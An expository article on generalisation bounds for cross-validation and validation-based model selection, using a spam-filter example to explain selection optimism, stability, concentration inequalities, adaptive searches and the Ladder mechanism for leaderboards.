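# Generalisation guarantees for cross-validation and validation-based model selection

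## What a validation score estimates and why selection distorts it

Model selection in machine learning is the choice of one trained model from several, usually by comparing their errors on data not used in training. The most common methods are forms of cross-validation, in which the developer trains on one part of the available data and measures error on another, often repeating this with the parts exchanged. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits the gap between a model's measured error and its error on new data. The chosen model's measured error tends to be lower than its error on new data, because selection favours models whose errors on the comparison data were low by chance.

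A spam filter will serve as the example. A developer has 500 emails, each with a label (spam or legitimate), and wants a rule that labels new ones. Training sets the rule's parameters, here one weight per word. It leaves other settings alone, and these are the hyperparameters. The one that matters here is the regularisation strength λ. Training minimises

(average loss on the training emails) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

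so a large λ holds the weights near zero and gives a crude, cautious rule, while a small λ lets the rule follow the training emails closely, accidents included. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the developer tries 20 values. Each value, together with the model trained under it, is a candidate, and T = 20 is the number of candidates. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, count this kind of tuning as model selection proper, since each strength confines training to a different set of rules.

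A loss is a number that grades one prediction against the truth. The plainest for spam is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on a new example z from the distribution on which it will be tested:

R(f) = E[loss(f, z)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the long-run error rate. We can't compute it because the distribution is unknown, so we estimate it from a finite sample. The training emails are a bad sample for this because training has already fitted the weights to them. The psychologist Larson made this point about regression in 1931, and *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) quotes the remark that a regression equation ordinarily finds "its use with data other than those from which it was derived".

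The remedy is to hold some emails back, for example by using n = 400 for training and m = 100 for validation. A candidate's validation score is its average loss on those 100 emails. For a single candidate fixed in advance, the validation emails are independent of the weights, so the expected score equals the risk. The score is still noisy. If a filter's true error rate is 0.10, its score varies across validation sets with a standard deviation of 0.03.

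K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and scoring. With K = 5, the developer splits the N = 500 emails into five folds of 100, trains on four folds and scores on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been used once for scoring, and averages the five scores. Trying 20 values of λ this way takes 100 training runs. Setting K = N, so that each fold is a single example, gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

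Test data are a further portion that the developer does not touch until the end. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, would reserve the word "test" for data with no role in development. By that standard the 100 validation emails are development data, because the developer uses them to choose λ, even though no weight was fitted to them.

### Four quantities behind one number

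A developer who reads "error 0.08" off a validation run may take it as an estimate of any of the following.

| Quantity | In the spam example |
|---|---|
| Risk of the model trained on the split | Error rate of the filter trained on 400 emails with a given λ |
| Risk of the retrained model | Error rate of the filter trained again on all 500 emails with the same λ |
| Average risk of the training procedure | Mean error rate of the filters that this λ would give on many fresh sets of emails |
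| Risk of the selected model | Error rate of whichever filter won the comparison of 20 |

If λ is fixed in advance, the held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the risk of the model trained on the training part of the split. K-fold cross-validation trains K such models, and its score is an unbiased estimate of their average risk.

Most developers then discard those models and retrain on all the data. The retrained filter usually has a slightly lower risk because it is trained on more emails, so the score is pessimistic. The section on stable training algorithms covers the size of this gap. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, simulated a classifier that compares one measurement with a threshold, using 100 examples from each of two classes and 1,000 simulated datasets. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the optimism of the training error, but its estimates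 of the error rate within each class were less accurate than the raw training error. The fold models have slightly different thresholds from the final model, and shifting a threshold reduces errors in one class and increases them in the other. Near the best threshold, a small shift barely changes the weighted total error, but it changes each class's error rate in proportion to the shift. Huang proved that the discrepancy between the fold models and the final model shrinks like N^(−1/3) for the class rates and like N^(−2/3) for the total. At N = 1,000 that is 0.1 against 0.01, up to constants. So a developer who cares much more about losing legitimate mail than about missing spam has less reason to trust the cross-validation estimate of the error rate on legitimate mail than the estimate of the total.

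A cross-validation score can track the average risk over training sets without tracking the risk of the model retrained on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied ordinary least squares regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance. They proved that, given the inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the risk of the model fitted to the same data. This is because the score depends only on the residuals, the risk depends only on the fitted coefficients, and residuals and coefficients are independent in this setting. So if two datasets share their inputs and differ only in their noise, the score computed on one is exactly as informative about the other's model as about its own.

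That theorem has narrow premises, and its practical importance depends on the size of the model. When the number of inputs stays fixed and the data grow, the difference between the two risks shrinks faster than the score's own error, so it does not matter in practice which one the score estimates. When the number of inputs grows along with the data, the difference persists. Lei separates four steps, each of which needs its own argument: from the score to the average risk of the fold models, then to the procedure's average risk at the smaller training size, then to its average risk at full size, and finally to the risk of the one model fitted to all the data.

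### Selection optimism

*Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) distinguishes using cross-validation to estimate the risk of a model chosen independently of the scores from using it to pick the candidate with the lowest score. Problems arise when the same score is used for both.

If the 20 filters were replaced with 20 classifiers that label each email by tossing a fair coin, each would have a risk of exactly 0.50. On 100 validation emails, each score would have mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.05. The lowest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected winning score is about 0.407. In 44% of validation sets, at least one classifier would score 0.40 or lower. On average, the developer would report an accuracy of about 59% for a classifier whose true accuracy is 50%.

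The validation gap is the risk of the selected model minus its validation score, here 0.50 − 0.407 = 0.093 on average. Selection optimism is the part of the gap caused by picking the best scorer, and in this example it accounts for the whole gap. Excess risk is the risk of the selected candidate minus the risk of the best one available, which is zero for the coins because they are all equally bad. The selected model's score can therefore be badly misleading even when no other candidate would have been a better choice. Arlot and Celisse make the related point that good selection depends on ranking the leading candidates correctly, which is different from estimating each one's risk well.

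The direction of the bias needs no coins. Write V(t) for the held-out score of candidate t and R(t) for its risk. The lowest score is never above any particular V(t), so its mean is never above the mean of any V(t), which is R(t). Hence

E[lowest score] ≤ lowest R(t) ≤ E[risk of the selected model]

The expected gap cannot be negative and is at least as large as the expected excess risk from a wrong choice, so any upper bound on the expected gap also bounds that expected excess risk.

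More validation data shrink the effect and more candidates enlarge it, at very different rates. With 1,000 emails, the best of 20 coins would score about 0.47. With 100 emails and 100 coins, it would score about 0.375. For a fixed list of 20 candidates and 100 examples, a general bound covered in the next section limits the average gap to 0.122, so the coins come fairly close to it. Real candidates usually fall well short. Filters with neighbouring values of λ make nearly the same mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together and choosing the best one adds less bias. And if one filter is far better than the rest, it is selected whichever emails are drawn, and its score stays nearly unbiased.

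Baygin and colleagues describe two biases in using the selected model's K-fold score to estimate its error after retraining on all the data. The smaller training sets make the estimate too high, and selecting the model by its score makes it too low. There is no reason for these biases to cancel.

According to Arlot and Celisse, Stone was the first to study leave-one-out cross-validation as a way to select models, and Stone's simulations had shown by 1974 that the winning score was biased. To address this, Stone proposed "double cross", which treats tuning as part of the training algorithm and cross-validates the whole procedure.

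### Two kinds of stability

One way to bound selection optimism is to count the candidates. If a search adjusts λ continuously, there is no finite list to count, so we instead measure how much the outcome depends on any single example. If no single example has much influence, the outcome cannot have adapted much to chance features of the sample.

Devroye and Wagner used an early version in 1979 for rules such as nearest-neighbour classification, where the closest training examples vote on a label. The older theory measured the size of the set of rules an algorithm could return. For nearest neighbours that size is infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee, but deleting one example changes the vote only in its own neighbourhood. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, made the idea a general tool with uniform stability. Two versions of uniform stability matter for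 tuning, and authors use the letter β for both.

Training stability concerns the training data S. For every S, every example i in it and every possible example z,

|loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S without i), z)| ≤ β

where A(S) is the model that algorithm A returns on S.

Validation stability concerns the validation data V. For every training set S, every pair V and V′ that differ in one example, and every z,

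E[loss(A(S, V), z) − loss(A(S, V′), z)] ≤ β

where A(S, V) is now the model that the whole tuning procedure returns, and E averages over any random choices inside the search. This definition comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*.

The spam filter shows how much training stability and validation stability can differ. If the developer fixes λ without looking at the validation emails, swapping one of them changes nothing, so validation stability holds with β = 0, however erratic the training. Now suppose that training is very stable for all 20 values of λ, and the developer picks the one with the lowest validation score. If two candidates are nearly tied, swapping one validation email can change which is selected, and the loss then switches between 0 and 1 on any email where the two filters disagree.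 Choosing the best from a list can therefore have no useful validation stability in the worst case, so the bounds for it come from counting the candidates.

Regularisation is the standard source of training stability. For training with a squared penalty like the filter's, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn), where κ limits the length of the input vectors and σ limits how steeply the loss changes with the prediction. With both equal to 1 and n = 400, λ = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.0125, while λ = 0.001 gives 1.25, which is too large to be useful. The result requires a loss that changes gradually. Under the 0-or-1 loss, β for a classifier that outputs bare labels can only be 0 or 1, so the theorems use a smoother loss instead.

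Training stability limits how far the training error and the leave-one-out score can be from the risk. Validation stability limits the validation gap, and Bao and colleagues proved that the expected gap is at most β in absolute value. This bound holds even if the training data come from a different distribution, for instance one with corrupted labels, as long as the validation and test data come from the same distribution. If the developer reshuffles the data between training and validation during the search, an example can be used for either, and *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) gives a combined definition of stability for that case.

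Bousquet and Elisseeff define stability by removing an example, while Bao and colleagues define it by replacing one, so their constants are not directly comparable. Stability under removal with constant β implies stability under replacement with constant 2β, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. The converse is false, as Lei shows with a procedure that returns the sample average when the number of examples is even and the average plus 1 when it is odd. Replacing an example barely changes the result, but removing one shifts it by about 1.

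### Expectation bounds and high-probability bounds

Theorems about the gap also differ in the type of bound they give. An expectation bound limits the average gap over all the datasets that could have been drawn, while a high-probability bound limits the gap on all but a small stated fraction δ of them. For the 20 coins, the average gap is 0.093, and the gap is at most 0.14 in about 96.5% of validation sets (δ ≈ 0.035).

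A developer has only one dataset, so a high-probability bound is more useful than an expectation bound. Large errors of opposite sign can cancel in an expectation. The theorem of Bao and colleagues limits the absolute value of the average gap, so a procedure whose gap was +0.1 on half of all datasets and −0.1 on the other half would satisfy it with β = 0.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a bound on the average squared gap into a high-probability bound, but the result grows like √(1/δ). Under uniform stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained growth like √(ln(1/δ)). At δ = 0.01, those factors are 10 and about 2.1. The slower growth in 1/δ requires a more stable algorithm. In Lei's account of leave-one-out cross-validation, the score converges to the risk if β goes to zero at any rate, whereas the exponential bound is informative only if β shrinks faster than 1/√N.

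Some methods build the high-probability guarantee into the selection. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), the user sets a target risk α and a failure probability δ, and the procedure must return a hyperparameter whose risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data used for selection. For the spam filter with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at most one dataset in ten may lead to a filter that mislabels more than 5% of new mail.

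## Choosing from a fixed list of candidates on held-out data

The spam developer trains T candidates on the training emails, scores all of them on the m validation emails and keeps the one with the lowest score. An inequality for a single model and a rule for adding up failure probabilities are enough to bound the validation gap.

### From one model to T models

Take one candidate t, fixed before the developer opens the validation data, and a loss between 0 and 1. Its validation score V(t) is an average of m independent losses, each with mean R(t), the risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays from its mean. In the form given by Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*,

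P(R(t) − V(t) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

and the same limit holds for errors in the other direction. The chance of an error of ε or more either way is therefore at most 2·exp(−2mε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R(t) − V(t)| ≤ sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

With δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.043. It does not depend on the model's size, how the developer trained it, or the distribution of the emails.

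The inequality does not apply directly to the model that wins a comparison, because selection biases its score. In Seldin's account, swapping one validation email for a new one can change which model wins, so the validation emails no longer represent new emails.

The way round this is to require all T scores to be accurate at once, so that it stops mattering which candidate wins. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If we allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/T, the total is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate on the list then satisfies

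|R(t) − V(t)| ≤ ε, where ε = range × sqrt(ln(2T/δ) / (2m))

and the range is the largest possible loss minus the smallest. Because the statement covers the whole list, it covers the winner under any selection rule, including "take the simplest filter that scores within a point of the best".

The excess risk does depend on picking the lowest score. Write s for the selected candidate and b for the one with the lowest risk. Then

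R(s) ≤ V(s) + ε ≤ V(b) + ε ≤ R(b) + 2ε

The outer steps follow from the accuracy of the scores, and the middle step holds because s has the lowest score. The excess risk is therefore at most 2ε.

The table gives ε for δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1.

| Candidates | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.183 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
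| 10,000 | 0.254 | 0.080 | 0.025 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the bound by a quarter. Halving the bound takes four times as much validation data. To size a validation set, solve for m:

m ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

For 100 candidates and a gap of 0.01, this is about 41,500 examples. The spam developer, with 20 values of λ, would need about 1,340 validation emails for a gap of 0.05 but has only 500 emails in total.

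The developer can also divide δ unevenly. Seldin gives each candidate a share π(t) of the failure probability, with the shares adding up to at most 1. The one-sided bound on how far that candidate's risk exceeds its validation score is then sqrt(ln(1/(π(t)δ)) / (2m)). Suppose the list has 100 values of λ, including a trusted default, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. With equal shares, every candidate's bound is 0.062. If the default gets half of δ and the other 99 split the rest equally, the default's bound falls to 0.043 and the others' rises only to 0.064. The developer must set the shares before seeing any validation scores.

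Uneven shares also allow a list with no fixed end. *Lecture 8* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives the i-th item a share of 6/(π²i²), where π is now the usual constant, and these shares add up to 1 over an infinite sequence. The hundredth candidate then has a bound of 0.080 at m = 1,000. The developer may stop whenever the scores look good enough, as long as the order of the list was fixed beforehand.

### When errors are rare

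Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable loss possible. A 0-or-1 loss has variance R(1 − R), which is 0.25 for a coin-tossing classifier but 0.0099 for a filter that mislabels 1% of its mail. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance v into account. Combined with the union bound, it gives for every candidate

R(t) − V(t) ≤ sqrt(2v·ln(T/δ) / m) + ln(T/δ) / (3m)

With T = 100, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, Bernstein's bound is 0.015 for a risk of 0.01, 0.040 for a risk of 0.1 and 0.064 for a risk of 0.5. The one-sided Hoeffding bound is 0.062 for all three. Bernstein's bound is therefore about a quarter of Hoeffding's when errors are rare and slightly larger when they are common. When v is close to zero, the second term dominates and Bernstein's bound shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m.

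The developer does not know v. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Seldin takes from Maurer and Pontil, replaces v with the variance of the observed losses and pays for this with a larger second term, 7·ln(2T/δ) / (3(m − 1)). For 0-or-1 losses there is a tighter tool, the kl inequality. It compares an observed error rate p with a possible true rate q through

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

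and the upper limit on the risk is the largest q for which kl(V(t), q) ≤ ln(T/δ)/m. A few lines of code find it by bisection. The table shows the resulting limits on the winner's risk for δ = 0.05.

| Inequality | 20 candidates, m = 100, winner scores 0.08 | 100 candidates, m = 1,000, winner scores 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.253 | 0.072 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.337 | 0.042 |
| kl | 0.206 | 0.028 |

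On 100 emails, the extra term makes the empirical Bernstein limit worse than Hoeffding's. The kl limit is the lowest in both columns, but even with that limit, a filter that scores 0.08 on 100 emails could have a risk of 0.2.

Another use of Bernstein's inequality removes the square root altogether, at the price of inflating the score. *Hold-out estimates of prediction models for Markov processes* (2022) does this for data in which each observation depends on the one before. For independent examples, doubling the score is enough to give

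R(t) ≤ 2V(t) + 8·ln(T/δ) / (3m)

which comes to 0.040 in the right-hand column of the table.

### Smaller bounds on the excess risk

Low variance in the difference between two candidates' losses also gives a tighter bound on the excess risk, even when every candidate makes many errors. Two filters with neighbouring values of λ mislabel mostly the same emails, and on those emails the difference between their losses is zero. Suppose each of 100 candidates disagrees with the best one on at most 10% of mail. The variance of the difference is then at most 0.1, and applying Bernstein's inequality to the differences at m = 1,000 limits the excess risk to 0.042, compared with 0.129 from the general bound of 2ε.

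Blanchard and Massart, in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2006), compare each candidate with the best possible rule, which predicts the likelier label for every input. Write D(t) for the risk of candidate t minus the risk of that rule. If labels are nearly certain, a candidate with a small D(t) can disagree with the best rule only on a few inputs, so the variance of the difference shrinks along with D(t). Their proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the differences, takes a union bound over the list and moves part of the variance term to the other side of the inequality. Suppose the likelier label has a probability of at least 0.9 for every input. Working out the constants in their theorem for this case, with its free parameter at 1/2, gives

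E[D(s)] ≤ 3 × (lowest D(t)) + 5.7 × (1 + ln T) / m

For 100 candidates, the last term is 0.032 at m = 1,000 and 0.0032 at m = 10,000. Because of the factor of 3, this bound is tighter than the distribution-free one in the next subsection at m = 1,000 only if the best candidate is within about 0.008 of the best possible rule. A smaller value of the free parameter brings the factor closer to 1 but increases the last term.

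The developer does not need to know how noisy the labels are, because the procedure is the same whatever the noise level. The guarantee is stronger when the labels are cleaner. Blanchard and Massart call it "somewhat disappointing" that such a crude method works this well, since more elaborate methods have difficulty adapting to unknown noise.

Inequalities of the same form hold in other settings. For regression with squared loss, *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) bounds the selected function's expected squared distance from the true function by twice the smallest such distance on the list, plus a term of order (ln T)/m. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a version for classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter, provided that inputs with almost evenly balanced labels are rare.

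### The average gap

The union bound gives a high-probability guarantee. Bao and colleagues bounded the average gap for the same procedure, in order to compare it with gradient-based tuning:

|E[R(s) − V(s)]| ≤ range × sqrt(ln T / (2m))

Their proof does not use the union bound. Let X(t) = R(t) − V(t). The winner's gap is one of these T numbers, so it is at most the largest of them. Each X(t) averages m independent terms with mean zero, and Hoeffding's lemma gives, for any positive number a and a loss between 0 and 1,

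E[exp(a·X(t))] ≤ exp(a²/(8m))

The exponential of the largest X(t) is at most the sum of all T exponentials. Taking logarithms then yields

E[largest X(t)] ≤ (ln T)/a + a/(8m)

The right-hand side is smallest at a = sqrt(8m·ln T), which gives the stated bound. The same argument applied to −X(t) proves the bound for the other sign.

With one candidate the bound is zero, as it should be, because the score of a model fixed in advance is unbiased. For 100 candidates it is 0.048 at m = 1,000 and 0.015 at m = 10,000. The bound also gives the 0.122 quoted earlier for the 20 coin-tossing classifiers. Their average gap of 0.093 is close to the bound because their scores are independent and as variable as a 0-or-1 loss allows. If 20 filters each had a risk of 0.10 and made their errors independently, the average gap would be about 0.052, but the bound would still be 0.122.

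Bao and colleagues also tested the procedure with random search, in which the developer draws the settings at random. On a task of learning features for handwritten characters, with 100 validation images, they tried up to 10,000 settings and saw no overfitting to the validation data. This is weak support for the slow growth with T, because the settings had about 200,000 dimensions and the validation loss hardly fell during the search, so there was little selection to cause a gap. They also prove that random search needs a number of settings exponential in the dimension to reach a low validation score. Since the bound depends on ln T, a search that long would make the bound depend on the dimension.

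### What must not depend on the validation data

All of these bounds require that neither the list of candidates nor the trained models depend on the validation data. The models do depend on the training data, so the proofs hold the training data fixed. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* states directly that, given the training data, the candidates are fixed and the validation examples are still independent draws. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses the same step for a single neural network, proving the bound for any fixed classifier and then applying it to the trained network.

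Krishnamurthy notes that the developer may use the training data in any way to draw up the list. Random search meets the condition, because its random values of λ don't depend on the validation emails. Early stopping, which keeps the saved version of a model with the lowest validation score, meets it if every saved version counts as a candidate. With 20 values of λ and 50 saved versions of each, T is 1,000, and the bound at m = 1,000 is 0.073, compared with 0.058 for 20 candidates. Candidates that the developer scored and threw away also count, since any of them could have been selected.

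Small leaks of validation data into training break the condition. If the developer uses the labels of all 500 emails to pick the 5,000 most informative words, every filter has adapted to the validation emails before any is scored. Having copies of one newsletter in both the training and validation sets has a similar effect. Adding candidates in response to earlier scores also breaks the condition, and the next section covers such searches.

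### Why stability does not give this guarantee

Picking the filter with the lowest score has no useful validation stability, because changing one email can flip the winner between two nearly tied filters. More validation data do not help, because if each filter gets some emails right that the other gets wrong, a near-tie exists on some validation set of every size. So β = 1 for every m, which is useless as a bound because an error rate never exceeds 1. A bound based on the number of candidates, here two, limits the average gap to 0.059 at m = 100 and 0.0059 at m = 10,000.

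The definition fails here because it takes the worst validation set, even though near-ties become rare as m grows. Two coin-tossing classifiers tie on 5.6% of validation sets with 100 emails and on 0.56% of those with 10,000. An average over validation sets would therefore give a useful number, but it shrinks only like 1/√m. For the two coins, the expected gap is 0.028 at m = 100 and 0.0028 at m = 10,000. Methods that move λ by small steps can have a β of order 1/m, as the section on gradient descent explains.

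The selected candidate can change from one validation set to another even when the risk barely changes. If two filters have risks of 0.100 and 0.101, a different validation set may well reverse their order, but choosing the worse one adds only 0.001 to the risk. The union bound limits this added risk but doesn't guarantee which filter is selected. Blanchard and Massart remark that selection on a single split is "quite unstable in practice", and give this as the reason practitioners prefer cross-validation.

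### Splitting the data between training and validation

Holding out more emails for validation leaves fewer for training. Seldin notes that with one validation example, the score is 0 or 1 and gives almost no information about the risk. With one training example, the score is precise, but most classifiers will give every input the same label. He writes that there is no "gold answer" for where to split the data between these extremes.

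Theory does explain why validation can take the smaller part. Krishnamurthy points out that the error from fitting a model grows with the complexity of its class, roughly like sqrt(d/n) for a class of complexity d, while the validation score only has to be accurate for T fixed models. Suppose the total error is sqrt(d/n) + sqrt(ln T/m), with constants ignored and n + m fixed. The sum is smallest when

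n/m = (d / ln T)^(1/3)

With T = 100, about 26% of the data should go to validation when d = 100, about 14% when d = 1,000, and under 2% when d = 1,000,000. These figures depend on the assumed error rates, but they show that the best share falls slowly as models grow.

*Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser* (2010) proves a bound with the same two parts, one that shrinks as the training set grows and one that shrinks as the validation set grows. It measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and a gap of 0.1 at δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 716,000 training examples and 5,500 validation examples. These totals are too large to guide dataset sizes in practice, but the lopsided ratio of training to validation examples does carry over.

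A poor split seldom does serious harm. Krishnamurthy puts the increase in excess risk at a factor of 2 at most, which is the effect of halving the training data when the error shrinks like 1/n. The factor is 1.4 when the error shrinks like 1/√n. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) studies trees that estimate how much likelier each point is under one distribution than under another. In that setting, selection leaves the convergence rate unchanged if the list of candidates is fixed and the size of the validation set is of the same order as that of the training set.

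### Choosing between classes of models

The developer often chooses between classes of rules, such as linear filters that use 50 words and linear filters that use 5,000. The natural benchmark is then the best rule in any of these classes, which may be better than every trained candidate. The developer can fall short of it by picking a class whose best rule is worse, or by failing to find the best rule in the chosen class.

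Marcondes and Peixoto (2023), in *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds and The Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning*, bound the error from choosing a model class and the error from training within it, for any distribution of the data when the loss is bounded. The developer trains and scores a model in each class, picks the class with the lowest score and then trains again in that class on a fresh sample. The probability that the total error exceeds ε is at most the sum of the probabilities that each of the two errors exceeds ε/2. The bound on the choice of class tightens when the best class beats the runner-up by a wide margin, because a wrong choice would then add at least that margin to the error.

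That bound requires the training scores to be accurate to within half the tolerance allowed for the validation scores. Both failure probabilities fall exponentially in the sample size times the squared tolerance, so they balance when there are four training examples for every validation example, the familiar 80/20 split. This ratio comes from the constants of a worst-case argument, so it is not necessarily the best split.

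Marcondes and Peixoto control the validation error over every rule in a class, although the developer scores only one trained model from each. For the validation step alone, a union bound over the trained models is often enough. A developer choosing among all subsets of 30 input variables has 2^30 (about a billion) classes, and the union bound at m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is only 0.11, though training that many models would be harder than bounding their error.

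*Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation* (2023) bounds the excess risk by the smallest sum of estimation error and approximation error among the candidate classes, plus terms for the developer's other choices, such as how precisely each training run minimises its objective. Because the terms add, making one ten times smaller than the rest barely improves the bound, but letting it grow ten times larger than the rest makes the bound much worse. If validation noise is around 0.06, for example, training every candidate to a precision of 0.0001 during the search would gain little.

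The main alternative to held-out data is structural risk minimisation, which trains on all the data and picks the class with the lowest sum of training error and a complexity penalty. Krishnamurthy proves that its risk is at most the smallest value, over all classes, of the best risk in the class plus twice the penalty. The penalty comes from a worst-case bound, and he warns that building it into the algorithm prevents the method from exploiting easy problems. Blanchard and Massart add that the constants in the penalties are unknown or too pessimistic, and that they outweigh the factor of 2 the method should gain by using all the data. They still see a use for penalties when observations are independent but do not share one distribution, as in regression at fixed input points. The held-out examples then no longer represent the ones the model will be used on, and the argument behind every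 bound in this section fails.

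## Searches guided by earlier validation scores

The bounds for a fixed list stop applying once a validation score influences which candidate the developer tries next. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to propose the next setting. Scores also guide the search when a developer sees λ = 0.01 beat λ = 0.1 and then tries 0.003, or when a competitor resubmits to a public leaderboard after reading the last score. Every candidate after the first then depends on the validation emails, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to its score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, cite a comparison in which Bayesian optimisation overfitted the validation data more than random search did. A later section covers such measurements.

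### Counting the possible histories

The union bound still holds if it covers every candidate the search could have produced. Suppose the spam developer tries five values of λ and then five more around the best one. The validation emails affect the second five only by determining which of the first five scored best. There are five possible second lists, so the developer could write down all 30 possible candidates before opening the validation data. At m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.060, against 0.055 for ten candidates fixed in advance.

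A developer who reacts to the exact scores has many more possible histories. With a 0-or-1 loss, a score on m emails can take m + 1 values. If the developer follows any fixed rule for turning past scores into the next candidate, there are at most m + 1 possible second candidates, (m + 1)² possible third ones and, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count them, (m + 1)^(T−1) possible candidates in round T. The earlier rounds add a negligible number. Putting this count into the union bound gives

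ε = sqrt(((T − 1)·ln(m + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

For m = 10,000, T = 50 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.15, compared with 0.02 for a fixed list of 50 candidates. The bound now depends on the number of candidates through √T instead of √(ln T). The same bound holds if the developer makes random choices, because the argument applies separately to each setting of the random seed.

The developer could get a bound of 0.138, slightly better than 0.15, without reusing any data, by splitting the 10,000 emails into 50 batches of 200 and scoring each candidate on a fresh batch. The history count also assumes that the developer sees only the scores. There are far more possible histories if the developer also reads the misclassified emails and writes rules for them.

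### A majority vote of random predictors

A simple construction by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, shows that growth like √(T/m) can really happen. It needs no training data and no knowledge of the task:

1. Generate T predictors that label every validation example by tossing a fair coin.
2. Obtain the validation score of each.
3. Keep those with an error of at most 0.5, which is about half of them.
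4. Submit the majority vote of the ones kept.

A predictor that got more than half of the validation labels right has a probability of about 0.5 + 0.4/√m of being right on any particular validation example. Taking a vote of roughly T/2 such predictors cancels much of their noise and preserves this advantage over chance. While T is well below m, the vote's validation accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.23·√(T/m). Its accuracy on new examples is still exactly 0.5.

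With m = 10,000 and T = 1,000, the vote has an error of about 0.43, whereas the best of 1,000 coin-tossers has an error of about 0.484. With T = 5,000, the vote's error falls to about 0.345. These gains are roughly a tenth of the bound from counting histories. The bound is therefore loose in its constant and its logarithm, but its dependence on T is right.

Only the final vote depends on the scores. All the other predictors could have been fixed in advance, so one adaptive step at the end of a long search is enough to make the validation score misleading. This step resembles ordinary practice, since developers often average the models that scored well on validation data. Rounding the scores does not help much. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack succeeds as long as the released scores are accurate to within 1/√m, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels. The competition platform Kaggle was rounding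 to 0.00001 at the time.

According to Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, an attacker can recover every label in a two-class problem from a number of exact scores proportional to m/ln m.

### Revealing less: the Ladder

Limiting the responses a developer can receive reduces the number of possible histories. Blum and Hardt's Ladder does this by reporting a new score only when it clearly improves on the best so far. The organiser fixes a step size η in advance and compares each candidate's validation score with the last released score. If the new score is lower by more than η, the organiser releases it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score, and the developer learns only that the candidate was not a clear improvement.

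The proof again counts possible histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each release lowers the best score by about η or more, so there can be only about 1/η releases. The rounds and values of these releases determine the whole history, so there are at most (4T/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories. The total error is then η plus a union-bound term of order sqrt(ln(T/η)/(ηm)). Increasing η hides larger changes in score but allows fewer histories, and the best balance gives an error of order (ln(Tm)/m)^(1/3).

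T now appears only inside a logarithm, but the exponent on m worsens from 1/2 to 1/3. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order sqrt(ln T/m), even for a fixed list. Feldman and colleagues report that adding noise to the Ladder improves the exponent to 2/5.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version. The developer receives one bit per candidate, "improved" or "not improved", and the search stops after a set number of improvements. The rounds in which the first j improvements came determine the best candidate at the j-th improvement. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, so there are as many possibilities as ways to choose j − 1 rounds out of T − 1. For T = 50 and j = 7 that is about 14 million, compared with roughly 10^196 for exact scores at m = 10,000.

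The table compares the guarantees for m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, with the Ladder's step size chosen to minimise its bound.

| What the developer sees | T = 50 | T = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any scores, but the list is fixed in advance | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| Exact scores, adaptive search | 0.151 | above 1 |
| Ladder | 0.147 | 0.170 |
| One bit per candidate, at most 7 improvements | 0.033 | 0.050 |

With 50 candidates, the Ladder is barely better than releasing every exact score. Its advantage appears in long searches, where the bound for exact scores is useless.

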